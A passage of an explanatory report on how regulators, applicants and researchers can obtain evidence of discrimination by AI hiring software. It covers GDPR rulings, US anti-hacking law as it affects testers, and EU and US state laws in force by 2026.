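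A regulator can require companies to hand over records they would refuse to give researchers, and it can approach the vendor and employer together. It can also act on simple evidence. The EEOC sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022 after an applicant who was rejected under her real date of birth reapplied with a later one and was offered an interview. The software contained a fixed rule that rejected older applicants, so the case did not depend on analysing AI. The company settled for $365,000. One pair of applications was enough to reveal the rule because it never varied, but would have proved little about a noisy ranking model.

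Requests for one's own data have the strongest legal backing in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to their personal data and, for decisions made solely by automated means, to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case involving the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet, an Austrian woman wanted to know why automated credit checks had led to her being refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to explain intelligibly which of her data it had used and how, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the answer contains a trade secret, it must submit the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person can see.

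In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had also ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor whose score largely decides who gets an interview. Applicants could then question the vendor directly, instead of being told by the employer that only the vendor has the answers.

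One person's explanation does not reveal a disparity between groups. Applicants could pool their files, but the volunteers are likely to be people who were rejected, a weakness the Workday declarations share. Pooled files are more useful for finding a suspicious rule than for measuring its effect.

Job applicants in the United States are trying a similar route in a pending case against the hiring company Eightfold AI. According to HR Dive, they allege that the company collected information from unverified sources to rank them without their knowledge. They are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute reports that companies compile on them. If the applicants win, some vendors may have to show people the files used to score them.

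Journalists obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model through public-records laws, but such releases are rare. These laws do not cover private employers, and an agency that licenses software may have no copy of the model. A government can avoid the latter problem by requiring access to the model and logs in the purchase contract.

The most detailed evidence about hiring software came from a voluntary agreement in which pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its application records, later ran its models for them, and could not veto their findings. The earlier auditors of pymetrics were similarly free to publish. A company can reasonably ask for the right to check a draft for personal data or trade secrets, but the results would be hard to trust if it also had to approve the conclusions.

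Vendors that expect good results are more likely to give researchers access voluntarily, so the products researchers can study may be fairer than the rest. No contract can solve this selection problem. Voluntary access also tends to penalise the companies that grant it. Pymetrics opened its records, and researchers then published evidence of adverse impact in its models, while vendors that refused had no comparable findings to explain.

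The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, which include discrimination. A national authority checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. A platform that objects on grounds of security or trade secrets must suggest another way to provide what the research needs. This part of the law took effect in October 2025.

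LinkedIn is one of the platforms covered, so researchers could ask for data on how it shows job advertisements to women and men. Workday and most other hiring vendors are not covered. Extending the procedure to them would be a promising reform because an authority, rather than the company, would judge the company's objections.

### Legal risks to people who test from outside

Sending fictitious applications requires no access agreement, but a website's terms of service usually forbid false accounts. For years US researchers feared that breaking those terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, were among those who challenged the law because they wanted to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles. In 2020 a federal court in Washington concluded that breaking a public website's terms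 does not by itself violate the Act.

The Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, narrowly in 2021. Under Justice Department policy since 2022, creating fictional accounts on hiring websites in breach of their terms is not enough for a criminal charge under the Act. That policy can change, and neither it nor the ruling stops a company from suing for breach of contract or closing the tester's account. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertisements. Researchers who get around technical barriers also face a risk under copyright law, and in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for people testing AI systems for bias.

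Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith testers who follow rules on disclosure and privacy, and not to suspend their accounts. Independent reviewers would decide who qualifies for the protection against suspension, so that a company could not exclude its critics. These promises would help testers of public models more than testers of hiring products, who also need an employer's settings.

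Companies have legitimate complaints about some tests. Invented applications take up recruiters' time and could push a real person off a shortlist. If each of the roughly 83,000 applications that Kline and colleagues sent took a recruiter one minute, the experiment used an average of about 13 hours of recruiters' time at each of the 108 companies. A protected test account, with no real applicants in the queue, would avoid both problems and give cleaner results. Only the vendor or employer can create one, so the law would have to require it.

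### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will eventually create many of the records that auditors lack. Providers of high-risk hiring systems will have to document their design, data and testing, and build in automatic logging. Employers that use these systems will have to tell applicants. National authorities will be able to demand the documentation and, under stricter conditions, source code, but the public and rejected applicants will not get the same access.

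Most of these duties do not apply to hiring systems until 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally cover a private company's existing system only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless another law sets a longer period, so an applicant who first suspects discrimination a year after a rejection may find that the employer has legally deleted the log. The GDPR and European discrimination law already apply, so people can request their data or sue now.

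The US federal government, by contrast, is retreating from disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281), and the Office of Legal Counsel later argued for a much narrower doctrine. Neither step changes Title VII or stops private lawsuits. But private plaintiffs cannot demand records until a lawsuit is under way, whereas the EEOC can demand them during an investigation. As the EEOC withdraws, the cost of obtaining evidence shifts to private plaintiffs, who are least able to pay it.

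Some states have partly addressed the lack of access to evidence. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. They also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or its absence, relevant to a discrimination claim. An employer that wants credit for its tests therefore has a reason to disclose them, which may make keeping them privileged less useful. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell applicants when they use it.

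Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026 and bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Applicants would still have to prove the discrimination, and this rule does not give anyone access to the vendor's data.

Colorado's 2024 law was the most ambitious at the time, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. In March 2026, when the law was due to start at the end of June, HR Dive wrote that it would require employers using high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. Under Texas's narrower approach, a disparate impact alone does not prove that a company meant to discriminate.

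These differences matter to an applicant whose employer, vendor and home are in three different states. Judge Lin's ruling that California law can cover decisions made elsewhere may help people who apply through a California vendor. It also gives vendors a reason to support a single, weaker federal rule. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, although an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law.
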